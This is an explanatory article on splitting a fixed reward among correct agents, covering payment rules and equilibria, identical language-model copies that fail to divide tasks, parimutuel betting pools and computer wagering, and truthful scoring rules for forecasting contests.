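# Splitting a fixed reward among correct AI agents: effects on truthfulness, exploration and coverage

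## How a split reward works

Under reward splitting, everyone who gives the correct answer, or finds the same thing, shares one fixed reward. In a racetrack betting pool, for example, the winning bettors share the pot. Animals feeding on one patch of food and scientists sharing credit for a joint discovery are looser examples. Engineers who build teams of robots or software agents can choose this rule deliberately, because they define the payoff that each agent tries to increase. An agent here is anything that picks an action and receives a payoff, such as a person, a drone or a copy of a language model (a program trained to produce text).

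Under a split reward, an agent earns the whole reward if it alone is correct, but little if many others are correct too. Agents can therefore gain by choosing differently from one another, which game theorists call anti-coordination. This incentive depends on how sharply an agent's reward falls when a second agent is also correct.

### Three payment rules

Take a finding of value *v* and suppose that *k* agents find it. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, ask how to spread agents over a set of resources, for instance drones over the edge of a wildfire. They write each agent's payoff as *v* × *f*(*k*), the value of the resource times a factor that depends only on how many agents chose it. Different choices of *f* give different payment rules:

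- Full pay: *f*(*k*) = 1. Every finder receives the whole value, however many there are.
- Equal split: *f*(*k*) = 1/*k*. The finders divide the value equally.
- Exclusive reward: *f*(1) = 1, and *f*(*k*) = 0 for two or more. A lone finder receives everything, and finders who coincide receive nothing.

These rules are points on a longer scale. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) divides the value by *k* raised to a power. A power of 0 gives the full reward, a power of 1 gives the equal split, and as the power grows without limit, the payoff approaches the exclusive reward. The word game Scattergories uses the exclusive reward, since an answer scores only if no other player wrote it down. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) also lets the factor that multiplies the value drop below zero, as when animals that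 meet at a patch fight and injure each other.

A small example, with values from Raghavan, shows the differences. Two agents each pursue one of two findings, A worth 3 or B worth 2, without seeing the other agent's choice. The table gives Agent 1's payoff, then Agent 2's, and the total value of the distinct findings they bring in.

| Agent 1, Agent 2 | Full pay | Equal split | Exclusive reward | Value found |
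|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| A, B | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| B, A | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| B, B | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Under the full reward, an agent earns 3 at A and 2 at B whatever the other agent does, so both choose A and nobody collects B. Under the equal split, each agent earns 1.5 if both stay at A, but either can earn 2 by moving to B. One of them moves, and together they earn 5. The exclusive reward also separates them, and gives them a stronger incentive to separate because they earn nothing if they stay together.

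The equal split separates the agents here only because B is worth more than half of A. If B were worth 1, an agent would get 1 for moving to B and 1.5 for staying on A, so both would stay on A and together earn 3 out of a possible 4. The exclusive reward would still separate them.

The rules also cost the sponsor different amounts. When both agents take A, full pay costs 6 for a finding worth 3, and the exclusive reward costs nothing even though the sponsor still gets the finding. The equal split always pays out exactly the value found. Ramaswamy and colleagues call such payoffs "budget-balanced" and argue that robot designers don't need this property, since a robot's payoff is a line of code and costs no money.

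### Where the agents come to rest

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Under full pay, the only equilibrium is A, A. That pair is not an equilibrium under the equal split, because either agent would gain half a point by moving to B. A, B is an equilibrium, because the agent on A would fall from 3 to 1 if it moved, and the agent on B would fall from 2 to 1.5. B, A is an equilibrium for the same reason. These two equilibria are equally good for the sponsor, but they differ in which agent gets the 3.

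That such resting points exist is no accident of the numbers. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. These are games in which the payoff of an option depends on how many agents choose it, and not on which agents they are. Every rule of the form *v* × *f*(*k*) gives a congestion game, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note, and every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in definite choices. The proof uses a potential function, a single number computed from the whole arrangement of agents that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent moves. For the equal split it is

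Φ = the sum, over all findings, of *v* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of agents on that finding and an empty finding contributes nothing.

Suppose one of the *k* agents sharing a finding worth *v* leaves it for a finding worth *w* that already has *m* agents. The agent gives up *v*/*k* and gains *w*/(*m* + 1). The potential Φ changes by the same amount, because the first finding's sum loses its last term, *v*/*k*, and the second's gains a new last term, *w*/(*m* + 1). If agents move only when they gain, every move therefore raises Φ. There are finitely many arrangements, and none can recur because Φ keeps rising, so the moves must stop. At that point no agent can gain by moving, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

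In the example, Φ is 4.5 at (A, A), 5 at (A, B) and (B, A), and 3 at (B, B). Moving from (A, A) to (A, B) raises Φ by 0.5, the difference between 2 and 1.5.

The same construction works for the other rules with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* replaced by *f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(*k*). For the exclusive reward, that sum is 1 whenever at least one agent is on the finding, so Φ is the total value found, and any move that benefits an agent also benefits the sponsor. Under the equal split, such a move can reduce the total value found. If two findings are worth 3 and 1 and each has one agent, the agent on the smaller finding can raise its reward from 1 to 1.5 by joining the other. Φ then rises from 4 to 4.5, but the total value found falls from 4 to 3.

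The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that a finding is worth the same to every agent. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, gave each player its own payoff function and proved that an equilibrium in which no player randomizes still exists, but that players who keep switching to their best reply can cycle without reaching one. From any starting point, at least one sequence of such switches leads to an equilibrium, but the players may not follow it.

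The other condition is that agents move one at a time. If both agents start on A under the equal split and reconsider at the same moment, each sees that it could earn 2 alone at B instead of 1.5 at A. Both move to B, where each earns only 1. Each then sees that it could earn 3 alone at A, so both move back.

### Copies that cannot talk

Copies of a language model can fail to divide up a task because they make the same choices. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of one model ten steps to collect eight coloured balls, with no way to exchange messages. The pair collected a ball only when exactly one copy reached for it. With the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) at zero, the pair never finished the task. The copies reached for the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Telling one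 copy that it was the Leader and the other that it was the Follower did not help, because these labels did not specify which ball each copy should take.

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and copies of one program necessarily run the same strategy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give self-driving cars with the same software as an example of agents that can only play symmetrically. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, expect this to be common wherever AI systems share source code or learned parameters. They also point out that agents with the same strategy can behave differently, since a strategy responds to what each agent observes. Two copies that both follow "take the nearest finding" will separate if they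 start in different places. Labels can also separate copies that both follow a strategy such as "take A if you are the Leader and B if you are the Follower". Yuan and colleagues prompted each copy to work out a division of labour from the shared scene and then take the part assigned to its label. Across their ball-collecting and similar tasks, the success rate was 99.6%, against 71.1% when each copy tried to predict its teammate.

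If two copies in the 3-and-2 game have no label, message or difference in what they see, any definite choice they make must be the same, either both on A or both on B. Neither outcome is an equilibrium under the equal split, so an equilibrium requires a mixed strategy, in which each copy chooses at random with set probabilities. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all agents use the same strategy, each agent picks A with probability 4/5.

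Emmons and colleagues explain why tossing a coin can be an equilibrium. Two identical taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The company earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same group. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the company earns 1.5 on average whichever group the other taxi chooses, so the other taxi can't improve the result by changing its strategy. Both taxis tossing coins is therefore an equilibrium. Identical taxis can't do better than this, but two differently programmed taxis would earn 2. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) makes the general point that a cooperative team never needs randomness if its members may follow different strategies, but sometimes does if they must share one.

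Agents that choose targets at random may still choose the same one. Yuan and colleagues prove that if *N* agents draw independently from the same distribution over *K* targets, the chance that they all land on different targets is at most (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). The bound is 1/2 for two agents and two targets, and 3/32, or about 9%, for four agents and four targets.

Agents can't reliably get the higher rewards of a separated equilibrium just by aiming for one, because there are two and the copies have no way to know which to choose. Tewolde and colleagues work through the game of chicken. If one driver holds firm and the other yields, the first earns 1 and the second loses 1. If both yield, both earn 0, and if neither does, each loses 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver yields nine times in ten and expects to lose 0.1. If each instead aims for the equilibrium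 that suits it best, both hold firm and each loses 10. The loss is smaller in the 3-and-2 game, where two agents that each aim for the 3 get 1.5 each.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models by having copies of each play single rounds of small games, after telling each copy that its counterpart ran the same model. Each pair's score could range from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. The models had most difficulty with anti-coordination games, in which players do best by choosing differently. Several models with publicly available weights, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because their copies mostly made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two stronger commercial models in the test, scored at least 0.86. Copies in truly identical positions should not be able to choose differently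 so reliably, but the experiment labelled them Player 1 and Player 2, and they may have used those labels to coordinate. Language models can also have trouble randomizing their choices. Those in *Failure to Mix* (2025) could work out the right mixed strategy for a small two-player game but then failed to play it.

### One right answer, or many things to find

The figures in the equal-split column of the payoff table above also fit a quite different situation. A sponsor offers a fixed reward of 5 for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and two agents who have seen the same evidence both think "yes" has a 60% chance of being correct. If only one agent says "yes", it expects 0.6 × 5 = 3. If only one says "no", it expects 0.4 × 5 = 2. If both say "yes", each expects 1.5, and if both say "no", each expects 1. The equilibria are the same as before, with one agent on each option.

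Here, however, the agent that switches to "no" gives an answer it believes is false. The sponsor receives one "yes" and one "no" and learns nothing, whereas paying each correct agent in full would have produced two honest answers. A payment rule is truthful if an agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it believes, so the equal split is not truthful here. With two agents, the incentive to switch disappears once they are more than two-thirds sure of "yes". The incentive grows with the number of agents; if ten agents all say "yes", any one of them gains by switching unless it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure.

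This does not happen when there are many separate things to find, because an agent that goes after B instead of A can still report a true finding. The natural measure in that case is coverage, the total value of the distinct things that at least one agent found, shown in the last column of the table. A duplicate, meaning a correct finding that another agent also submitted, adds nothing to coverage. This holds only if one finder is enough to secure the whole value, an assumption that Collet and Korman concede may be too strong for animals at a large patch of food.

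Some settings have a single right answer but let agents choose which evidence to study before they give it. For example, two documents may bear on the question, one more reliable than the other. If every correct agent receives the full reward, they all read the more reliable document. They then share its errors, and a hundred votes carry no more information than one. An agent that reads the neglected document will be wrong more often, but when it is right, the others are more likely to be wrong, so a split reward gives it a larger share. Reading that document is a form of exploration, which means spending effort on options or sources that others leave alone, including ones that look worse at the outset. An agent that explores in this way can differ from the others and still report what it believes. But if the same split also governs the final answer, agents still have an incentive to misreport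 after they finish reading.

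## Parimutuel betting pools

### How a pool pays

Racetrack betting comes close to an equal split. In a parimutuel pool, all the money bet on a race goes into one pot. The operator keeps a fixed percentage, and those who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. The bettors bet against one another, and the operator earns the same whichever horse wins.

*Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) studies the betting pools of the Japan Racing Association, which keeps 20% of the money bet on which horse will win. If a horse with a share *s* of that money wins, it returns 0.8/*s* yen for each yen bet on it. For example, if bettors put 600 yen on horse A and 400 on horse B, the operator keeps 200 and pays out 800. Each yen bet on A returns 1.33 yen if A wins, and each yen bet on B returns 2 yen if B wins.

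Bettors don't know these figures when they bet, because the figures depend on the final shares. Racetracks show provisional odds while betting is open, but later bets can change them a lot. In a typical race in the Japanese data, about a quarter of the money has arrived 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half arrives in the last five minutes.

Operators also need a rule for races where nobody backed the winner. Under ARCI's *Model Rules of Racing* (2023), a template from an association of racing regulators, the pot then goes to those who backed the horse that finished second or, if nobody did, the one that finished third. If nobody backed any of the three, everyone gets a refund.

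### When all the bettors believe the same thing

Suppose *n* agents each stake one unit on A or B, and all believe that A has probability *p*, greater than a half. They are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payout. The operator's deduction shrinks both payouts by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice between them and can be left out here. The rule that nobody gets anything if nobody named the winner can also be left out.

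If all *n* agents name A, each gets its own unit back when A wins, so each expects *p*. An agent that switches to B takes the whole pot of *n* units when B wins, and expects *n*(1 − *p*). Staying on A is best only if *p* ≥ *n*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

This gives the thresholds of two-thirds for two agents and 10/11 for ten in the sponsor's yes-or-no question. A hundred agents will all name A only if they are at least 99% sure of it. Paying out on the second horse lowers the threshold slightly, to (*n* − 1)/*n* in a two-horse race, because agents who all named A would then get their money back even when B won. Two agents could both name A if they thought it more likely than not, but ten would still need to be 90% sure.

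When the agents are less sure than this, some of them move to B. If a share *x* of a large pool is on A, a unit on A pays 1/*x* when A wins and a unit on B pays 1/(1 − *x*) when B wins. Agents keep moving to the better bet until the expected payoffs, *p*/*x* and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), are equal, which happens only when *x* = *p*. So if everyone thinks A has a 60% chance, 60% of the agents name A.

Identical agents that cannot communicate have to randomize. Take two agents and let each name A with probability *q*. If A wins, an agent on A receives 1 if the other agent is there too and 2 if not, which averages 2 − *q*. An agent on B averages 1 + *q* when B wins. The two bets are equally good when *p*(2 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*), so *q* = 3*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.6 each agent names A with probability 0.8, the same 4/5 as in the game with findings worth 3 and 2. For larger pools, Ottaviani and Sørensen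 (2010) give a general formula for the expected payout. Without a deduction, a winning bet on A pays (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)/*q* on average. Setting the two bets equal again gives these figures for a shared belief of 60%:

| Number of agents | Belief at which all would name A | Chance that each names A | Chance that a given agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 80% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 67.8% | 53.6% |
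| 10 | 90.9% | 60.1% | 52.0% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 60% | 52% |

An agent that named the more likely outcome would be right 60% of the time. In a large pool, 40% of the agents knowingly name the less likely one, so an agent picked at random is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, barely better than chance.

Still, the pool as a whole is informative. Under full pay all the agents would name A, and a sponsor would learn only that they think A is more likely than not. The 60–40 division tells the sponsor how sure they are. So the split reward is bad for a sponsor who asks one agent and acts on the answer, but may be good for one who counts all the answers and knows to read the count as a probability. (There are payment rules, which forecasting contests can use, that ask each agent for its probability directly and reward honesty.)

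### Bettors who divide their money

These agents misreport partly because each must put its whole stake on one outcome. In 1956, John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, analysed a different kind of bettor, one that bets repeatedly, reinvests its winnings and wants its money to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose such an agent bets all its money each time, a fraction *b* on A and the rest on B, and that a winning unit pays *o*(A) or *o*(B). Its money is multiplied by *b* × *o*(A) if A wins and by (1 − *b*) × *o*(B) if B wins. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers, which is

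*p* log *b* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *b*) + *p* log *o*(A) + (1 − *p*) log *o*(B).

The last two terms contain the odds but not *b*, so the agent's choice of *b* doesn't affect them. The sum of the first two is largest at *b* = *p*, so an agent that thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% of its money on A whatever the odds are.

A Kelly bettor bets on both outcomes because putting everything on the better one eventually loses it all. Suppose both outcomes pay twice the stake. A risk-neutral agent bets everything on A and expects to multiply its money by 1.2 in each race, but it loses everything the first time B wins. Its chance of having any money left after ten races is 0.6%. The Kelly bettor's money is multiplied by 1.2 when A wins and by 0.8 when B wins, and grows by about 2% per race over the long run.

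Now the agent's bet honestly states its belief, and the sponsor can read that belief from one agent without counting the rest. If Kelly bettors disagree, each outcome's share of the pool equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each bettor has. Agents whose beliefs fit the results gain money, and so gain influence over later pools. If nothing is deducted from the pool, an agent's share of all the money changes after each race exactly as Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence.

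The result holds only if the agent has to bet everything. If it can keep some money back, the odds matter again, and in a pool with a 20% deduction and shares that match its beliefs, it does best not to bet. The derivation also treats the odds as fixed, although a large stake changes them. But when everyone holds the same belief *p* and the others divide their money by *p*, an agent of any size still does best by dividing its own the same way.

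### Bettors who know different things

Real bettors hold different beliefs. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, model a large pool in which everyone starts from the same estimate and then receives a private signal, such as a tip from a stable. They all bet one unit at the same time, without seeing the final odds.

Private signals remove most of the incentive to misreport. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if the outcomes start out equally likely and the signals favour none of them, it is an equilibrium for each bettor to back the outcome it thinks most likely. The signals already spread the bets across the outcomes, so bettors have no crowded outcome to avoid.

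Some misreporting returns when one outcome is favoured in advance. Suppose bettors start with a 60% belief in A, and each gets a signal that, had they started at 50%, would have left their belief equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100%. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium condition, they bet on A only if they think its chance is above about 54%. Those who put it between 50% and 54% bet on B even though they think A is more likely, but they make up only about 4% of the pool, compared with 40% when everyone held the same 60% belief. Having different evidence therefore makes agents paid by an equal split much more likely to answer honestly, a benefit that copies of one model reading the same documents don't get.

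The drawback is that an outcome's share of the pool no longer matches its probability. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, two outcomes are equally likely at first, and each bettor independently has a two-thirds chance of backing the right one. Suppose outcome 1 gets exactly one more bet than outcome 2. The other bets cancel out, and the extra one makes outcome 1 twice as likely as outcome 2, so its probability is 2/3 however many people bet. But its share of the money depends on the number of bettors. It is 2/3 with three bettors and only 50.5% with 101. If 56 of the 101 bettors back outcome 1, its share is still only 55%, even though a margin of 11 independent bets makes it about 2,000 times as likely as outcome 2.

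In a large pool, the leading outcome is therefore a better bet than its odds suggest, and the trailing outcome is a worse one. Bettors can't correct this because they see the final odds only after betting has closed. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect a much weaker effect at real racetracks, because bettors' signals overlap and the results depend partly on unpredictable chance.

In small or badly informed pools, by contrast, the favorite's share of the money exceeds its chance of winning. With a single bettor, the chosen outcome has 100% of the money but only a 2/3 chance of winning. Lotteries are the limiting case, because players know nothing about which numbers will come up. Every combination is equally likely and the winners share the jackpot, so a popular combination pays less without being more likely to win.

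### Favourites and longshots

In racing data, bettors lose more money, on average, on longshots than on favourites, as the large-pool model predicts. Researchers have documented this favourite-longshot bias since the 1940s.

In about 894,000 runs by horses in Japanese races between 2004 and 2023, Hanyu and colleagues found that each one-point rise in a horse's final odds went with a fall of 0.14 yen in the average return on a 100-yen bet. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen by 10% in the last five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 yen than those whose odds had not changed. At the median odds, this is about 14 times the difference in return between two horses whose final odds are 10% apart. Earlier movements in the odds showed no such consistent pattern. One would expect these results if well-informed bettors wait until the end because an early bet would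 reveal their information.

Older explanations for the bias are that bettors may enjoy risk or overestimate small chances. Hanyu and colleagues show that it is hard to distinguish these explanations from private information using final odds alone. They simulated races in which private information was the only cause of the bias, then fitted several standard models of bettors' preferences to the results. A model in which bettors distort probabilities fitted best, although no simulated bettor did so. In the real data, the bias is weaker on wet or damaged tracks, where private information is presumably less reliable, and this supports the private-information explanation. The bias is also weaker in races with more late betting, which fits that explanation less well. The researchers suggest that poorly informed people join in when late betting is heavy, but they cannot check this.

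A laboratory experiment gives some support to the psychological explanations. Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, had groups of eight people, each with different information, bet in turn over twenty rounds. The bias appeared when people only placed bets but disappeared when the same people also had to estimate each outcome's probability. The pool's rules were the same in both cases, so they cannot be the whole cause of the bias.

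A similar bias also appears in markets without a pool. On Polymarket, an online market, traders buy contracts at a known price, and each contract pays a dollar if an event happens. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades there. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. Surprise at the final odds can't explain this, because the buyers knew their price. The size of the effect depends heavily on the counting method. Under a method that first groups related contracts by event, the cheap contracts gained 4.1 cents per dollar, and the two-sided pattern was absent in sports.

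### Computer programs in the pools

Some of the largest bettors in these pools are now computer programs. William Benter, who bet with a syndicate in Hong Kong, published a widely used method in the 1990s. It combines two estimates of each horse's chance of winning (Benter, 2008, *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*). The first, *f*, comes from a statistical model of the horse's record and the race conditions. The second, *π*, is the public's estimate, taken from the odds. The final probability is proportional to *f* raised to one power times *π* raised to another, with both powers fitted to past races. If the fitted power on *f* were zero, the model would add nothing to the public's estimate.

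The program then looks for horses whose chances of winning it estimates differently from the public. In a pool with a 20% deduction, a bet makes money on average only if the program's estimate is more than 1.25 times the horse's share of the pool. The horse most likely to win is often a bad bet by this test, and an unpopular outsider may be a good one. Betting on the outsider isn't misreporting, since nobody reads the bet as a forecast of the winner.

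Betting programs that pick the same underpriced horse reduce each other's expected profit. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 dollars, with 1,600 of it on a horse whose true chance is 25%. A program betting alone does best to stake about 233 dollars, for an expected profit of 27. If a second program independently stakes the same amount, the odds shorten and the expected profit falls to about 3 dollars each. With three programs, each has an expected loss of 16 dollars. Programs can stake less to allow for rivals, but how much less is a guess, because they all bet at the last moment. According to DRF's *Global Symposium on Racing* (2025), a report in the *Daily Racing Form*, they bet late because they can best estimate how their own bets will change the odds just before the pool closes.

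The industry calls this computer-assisted wagering and in practice defines it by speed, usually with a threshold of six bets per second. DRF put computer-assisted wagering at 25% to 35% of all American pool betting, while TDN's *State of the Industry* gives 20% to 30% of a 2025 total of about $11.8 billion. Track operators have better data for their own tracks. At Santa Anita in California, the programs accounted for 22.9% of all betting between July 2024 and June 2025, but only 11.2% of simple bets on the winner, where the track charged them more. Those figures are from BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*, an interview with the head of a platform that serves such bettors and belongs to two racetrack companies. *I Think We've Got A Problem* (Ross, 2025) reports an overall share of about 24% at Keeneland in Kentucky in autumn 2025.

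The economists Gramm and McKinney estimated the programs' share without the operators' help in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*. Tracks run by the New York Racing Association offer two similar bets a day on the winners of five races in a row. The association admitted the programs to the early bet and barred them from the late one. In 2022, 8.4% of the money in the early pool arrived in the final update before the start, compared with 2.2% in the late pool. By 2025, the figures were 28.8% and 9.4%, a gap of about 20 percentage points that roughly measures the programs' share. For bets on the first three or four finishers in exact order, Gramm and McKinney estimate that the share is at least 30% to 35%.

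It is harder to establish whether the programs bet on the same horses. Elite Turf Club's *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter from the same platform to California's regulator, acknowledges that late swings in the odds depend partly on whether several programs back the same horse. It adds that Santa Anita audits how closely the programs' bets agree, but gives no figure for that agreement. In the races sampled by one audit, the programs supplied 17% of the money bet on winners and 43% of what arrived in the last minute.

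According to the letter, the programs collectively lost every bet in several of the sampled races, so none of them had backed the winner. Each program usually backs two or three horses in a race. If ten programs each picked two horses out of eight at random and independently, they would all miss the winner only about 6% of the time. Several such races in a small sample would point to heavy overlap in the programs' picks. But Elite Turf Club doesn't give the size of the sample or the number of programs active in each race, and with only two or three active, a complete miss would be common even without overlap.

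The odds offer indirect evidence. A Kentucky legislator told Ross that he had backed a horse at 21–1 as it entered the starting gate, and that it won at 8–1, so its share of the pool must have more than doubled in between. Past the Wire's *Better Late Than Never*, a commentary, reports Gramm's counts of horses whose share grew by at least half in the final update. There were 684 at Gulfstream Park and 378 at Churchill Downs, but only 14 at the New York tracks, which had restricted the programs in that pool. The counts cover different periods, so they are only loosely comparable, and a single program with enough money could cause such a jump alone. Human bettors also cause late swings. During Santa Anita's autumn 2025 season, when the programs had almost disappeared from the pool for winners, the winning horse's odds still fell by 10% or more in the last 30 seconds in 15% of races, according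 to BloodHorse.

The programs' returns are also consistent with crowding. Santa Anita aims for the programs to get back no more than about 90 cents per dollar bet, and Elite Turf Club wrote that they were within that limit. With a 20% deduction the average bettor gets back 80 cents, so the programs beat the public but not the deduction. The business depends on rebates, which Gramm and McKinney say often return half the deduction. Here that would be 10 cents per dollar bet, enough to bring the programs roughly to break-even as a group. Competition for the same mispriced horses would produce that result, but so would programs that rarely overlapped and were only moderately good at picking horses.

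New York extended its limits to most other pools in February 2026, allowing the programs no more than six bets per second in the last two minutes. DRF's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that the programs' share of betting in New York fell from 20–22% to 12–13%, and that an index of late swings in bets on the first two finishers fell from 5.95 to 2.59. Most of the decline came from two of the roughly 20 such bettors, who left. Most of the others now place most of their bets just before the two-minute cutoff, so they still bet at nearly the same time as one another.

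## Forecasting contests with a fixed prize fund

Agents in a forecasting contest report a probability instead of naming a winner, as they would in a betting pool, so an agent that is 60% sure can report 60%. How the organiser turns reports into prizes determines whether the agent does best by reporting its true belief.

### Scoring one forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster its highest expected score when it reports what it believes. A common example is the quadratic score, 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance. If it reports 0.6, it scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if not, which averages 0.76. Reporting 0.5 averages 0.75, and reporting 1 averages 0.6. A report that differs from the belief by *d* lowers the expected score by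 *d*², so a small misreport loses very little, such as 0.0001 for reporting 0.61.

Some natural formulas fail this test. *Scores FAQ*, a help page on the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who knows that a die has a 17% chance of landing on six expects a higher score for reporting 5% (0.8) than for reporting 17% (0.72).

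An organiser that pays each forecaster according to a proper scoring rule gets honest reports, but the total payout grows with the number of forecasters. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Most contests rank forecasters by total score and reward only those at the top, partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small ones.

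### When only first place pays

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has probability 0.6, and the one with the best quadratic score on that event wins the whole prize. If they all report 0.6, they tie and each expects a tenth of the prize. If one reports 0.61 while the others still report 0.6, it has the best score whenever the event happens, so it expects 0.6 of the prize. Its expected score is 0.0001 worse, but the prize depends only on rank.

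The others can respond by reporting an even higher probability or by going below everyone else. Only the highest report can win if the event happens, and only the lowest can win if it doesn't, so the forecasters end up reporting 1 or 0. With ten forecasters, six report 1 and four report 0. This is the equal split again, with the same 60–40 division as in a large betting pool, even though the organiser asked for probabilities and used a proper scoring rule.

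Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study a milder case, in which two forecasters care about both their scores and beating each other. They show that a forecaster that wants to beat its rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than it believes, and how a decision maker who expects this can revise the reported probabilities.

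A forecaster can sometimes gain more by misreporting slightly than by giving an extreme estimate. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, three forecasters estimate a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest estimate wins. If all three report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If the other two stay at 0.5, a forecaster who moves to just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, while one who moves to 0 wins a quarter of the time.

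A first-place prize can also go to someone other than the best forecaster. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice, the best forecaster, cannot win.

Using many questions reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In 2017 the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict an American college basketball tournament, with 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes.

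A sponsor that averages the reports may not mind some exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and two co-authors in which forecasters have both shared and private information, and a simple average of their competitive reports is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that some other methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

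### Paying for the difference from the average

One way to restore honesty is to pay each forecaster according to how far its score exceeds the average. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed this for forecasters with equal stakes, and Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended it to unequal ones. In their version, weighted-score wagering, agent *i* stakes an amount *m*ᵢ, reports a probability, and receives

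*m*ᵢ × (1 + *s*ᵢ − *S*).

Here *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s score under a proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1, and *S* is the average of all the agents' scores, weighted by their stakes. An agent profits if its score is above *S*, and no agent can lose more than its stake.

For example, suppose one agent stakes 10 dollars on a report of 0.6 and another stakes 30 dollars on a report of 0.9. If the event happens, they score 0.84 and 0.99, and the stake-weighted average is 0.9525, so the first agent pays the second about 1.13 dollars. If the event doesn't happen, the second pays the first about 3.38 dollars. Each agent expects to gain about 68 cents, based on its own belief.

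The payouts always add up to the total staked, *M*. The agents' own scores add *m*₁*s*₁ + *m*₂*s*₂ + … to the payouts, and this sum equals *M* × *S* by the definition of a weighted average. The subtracted terms also add up to *M* × *S*, so the two cancel and leave *M*.

To see that the rule is truthful, collect everything in agent *i*'s payout that depends on its own report. Its score appears once directly and once inside *S*, where it has weight *m*ᵢ/*M*. Its expected payout is therefore

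*m*ᵢ × (1 − *m*ᵢ/*M*) × (its expected score) + terms that its report doesn't affect.

The multiplier is positive as long as another agent has staked something, so the agent does best by maximizing its expected score. Because the scoring rule is proper, it does this by reporting its belief, whatever the other agents report.

An agent also gains nothing by splitting its stake among several accounts that make the same report. Lambert and colleagues prove that only weighted-score rules combine this property with truthfulness, exact balance, equal treatment of agents and the requirement that one agent's expected gain never raises another's. These rules scale payments by a factor that may depend on the total staked. Their weak point is participation, because agents that agree just get their stakes back, so the rules attract money only from agents that think they know better than the rest.

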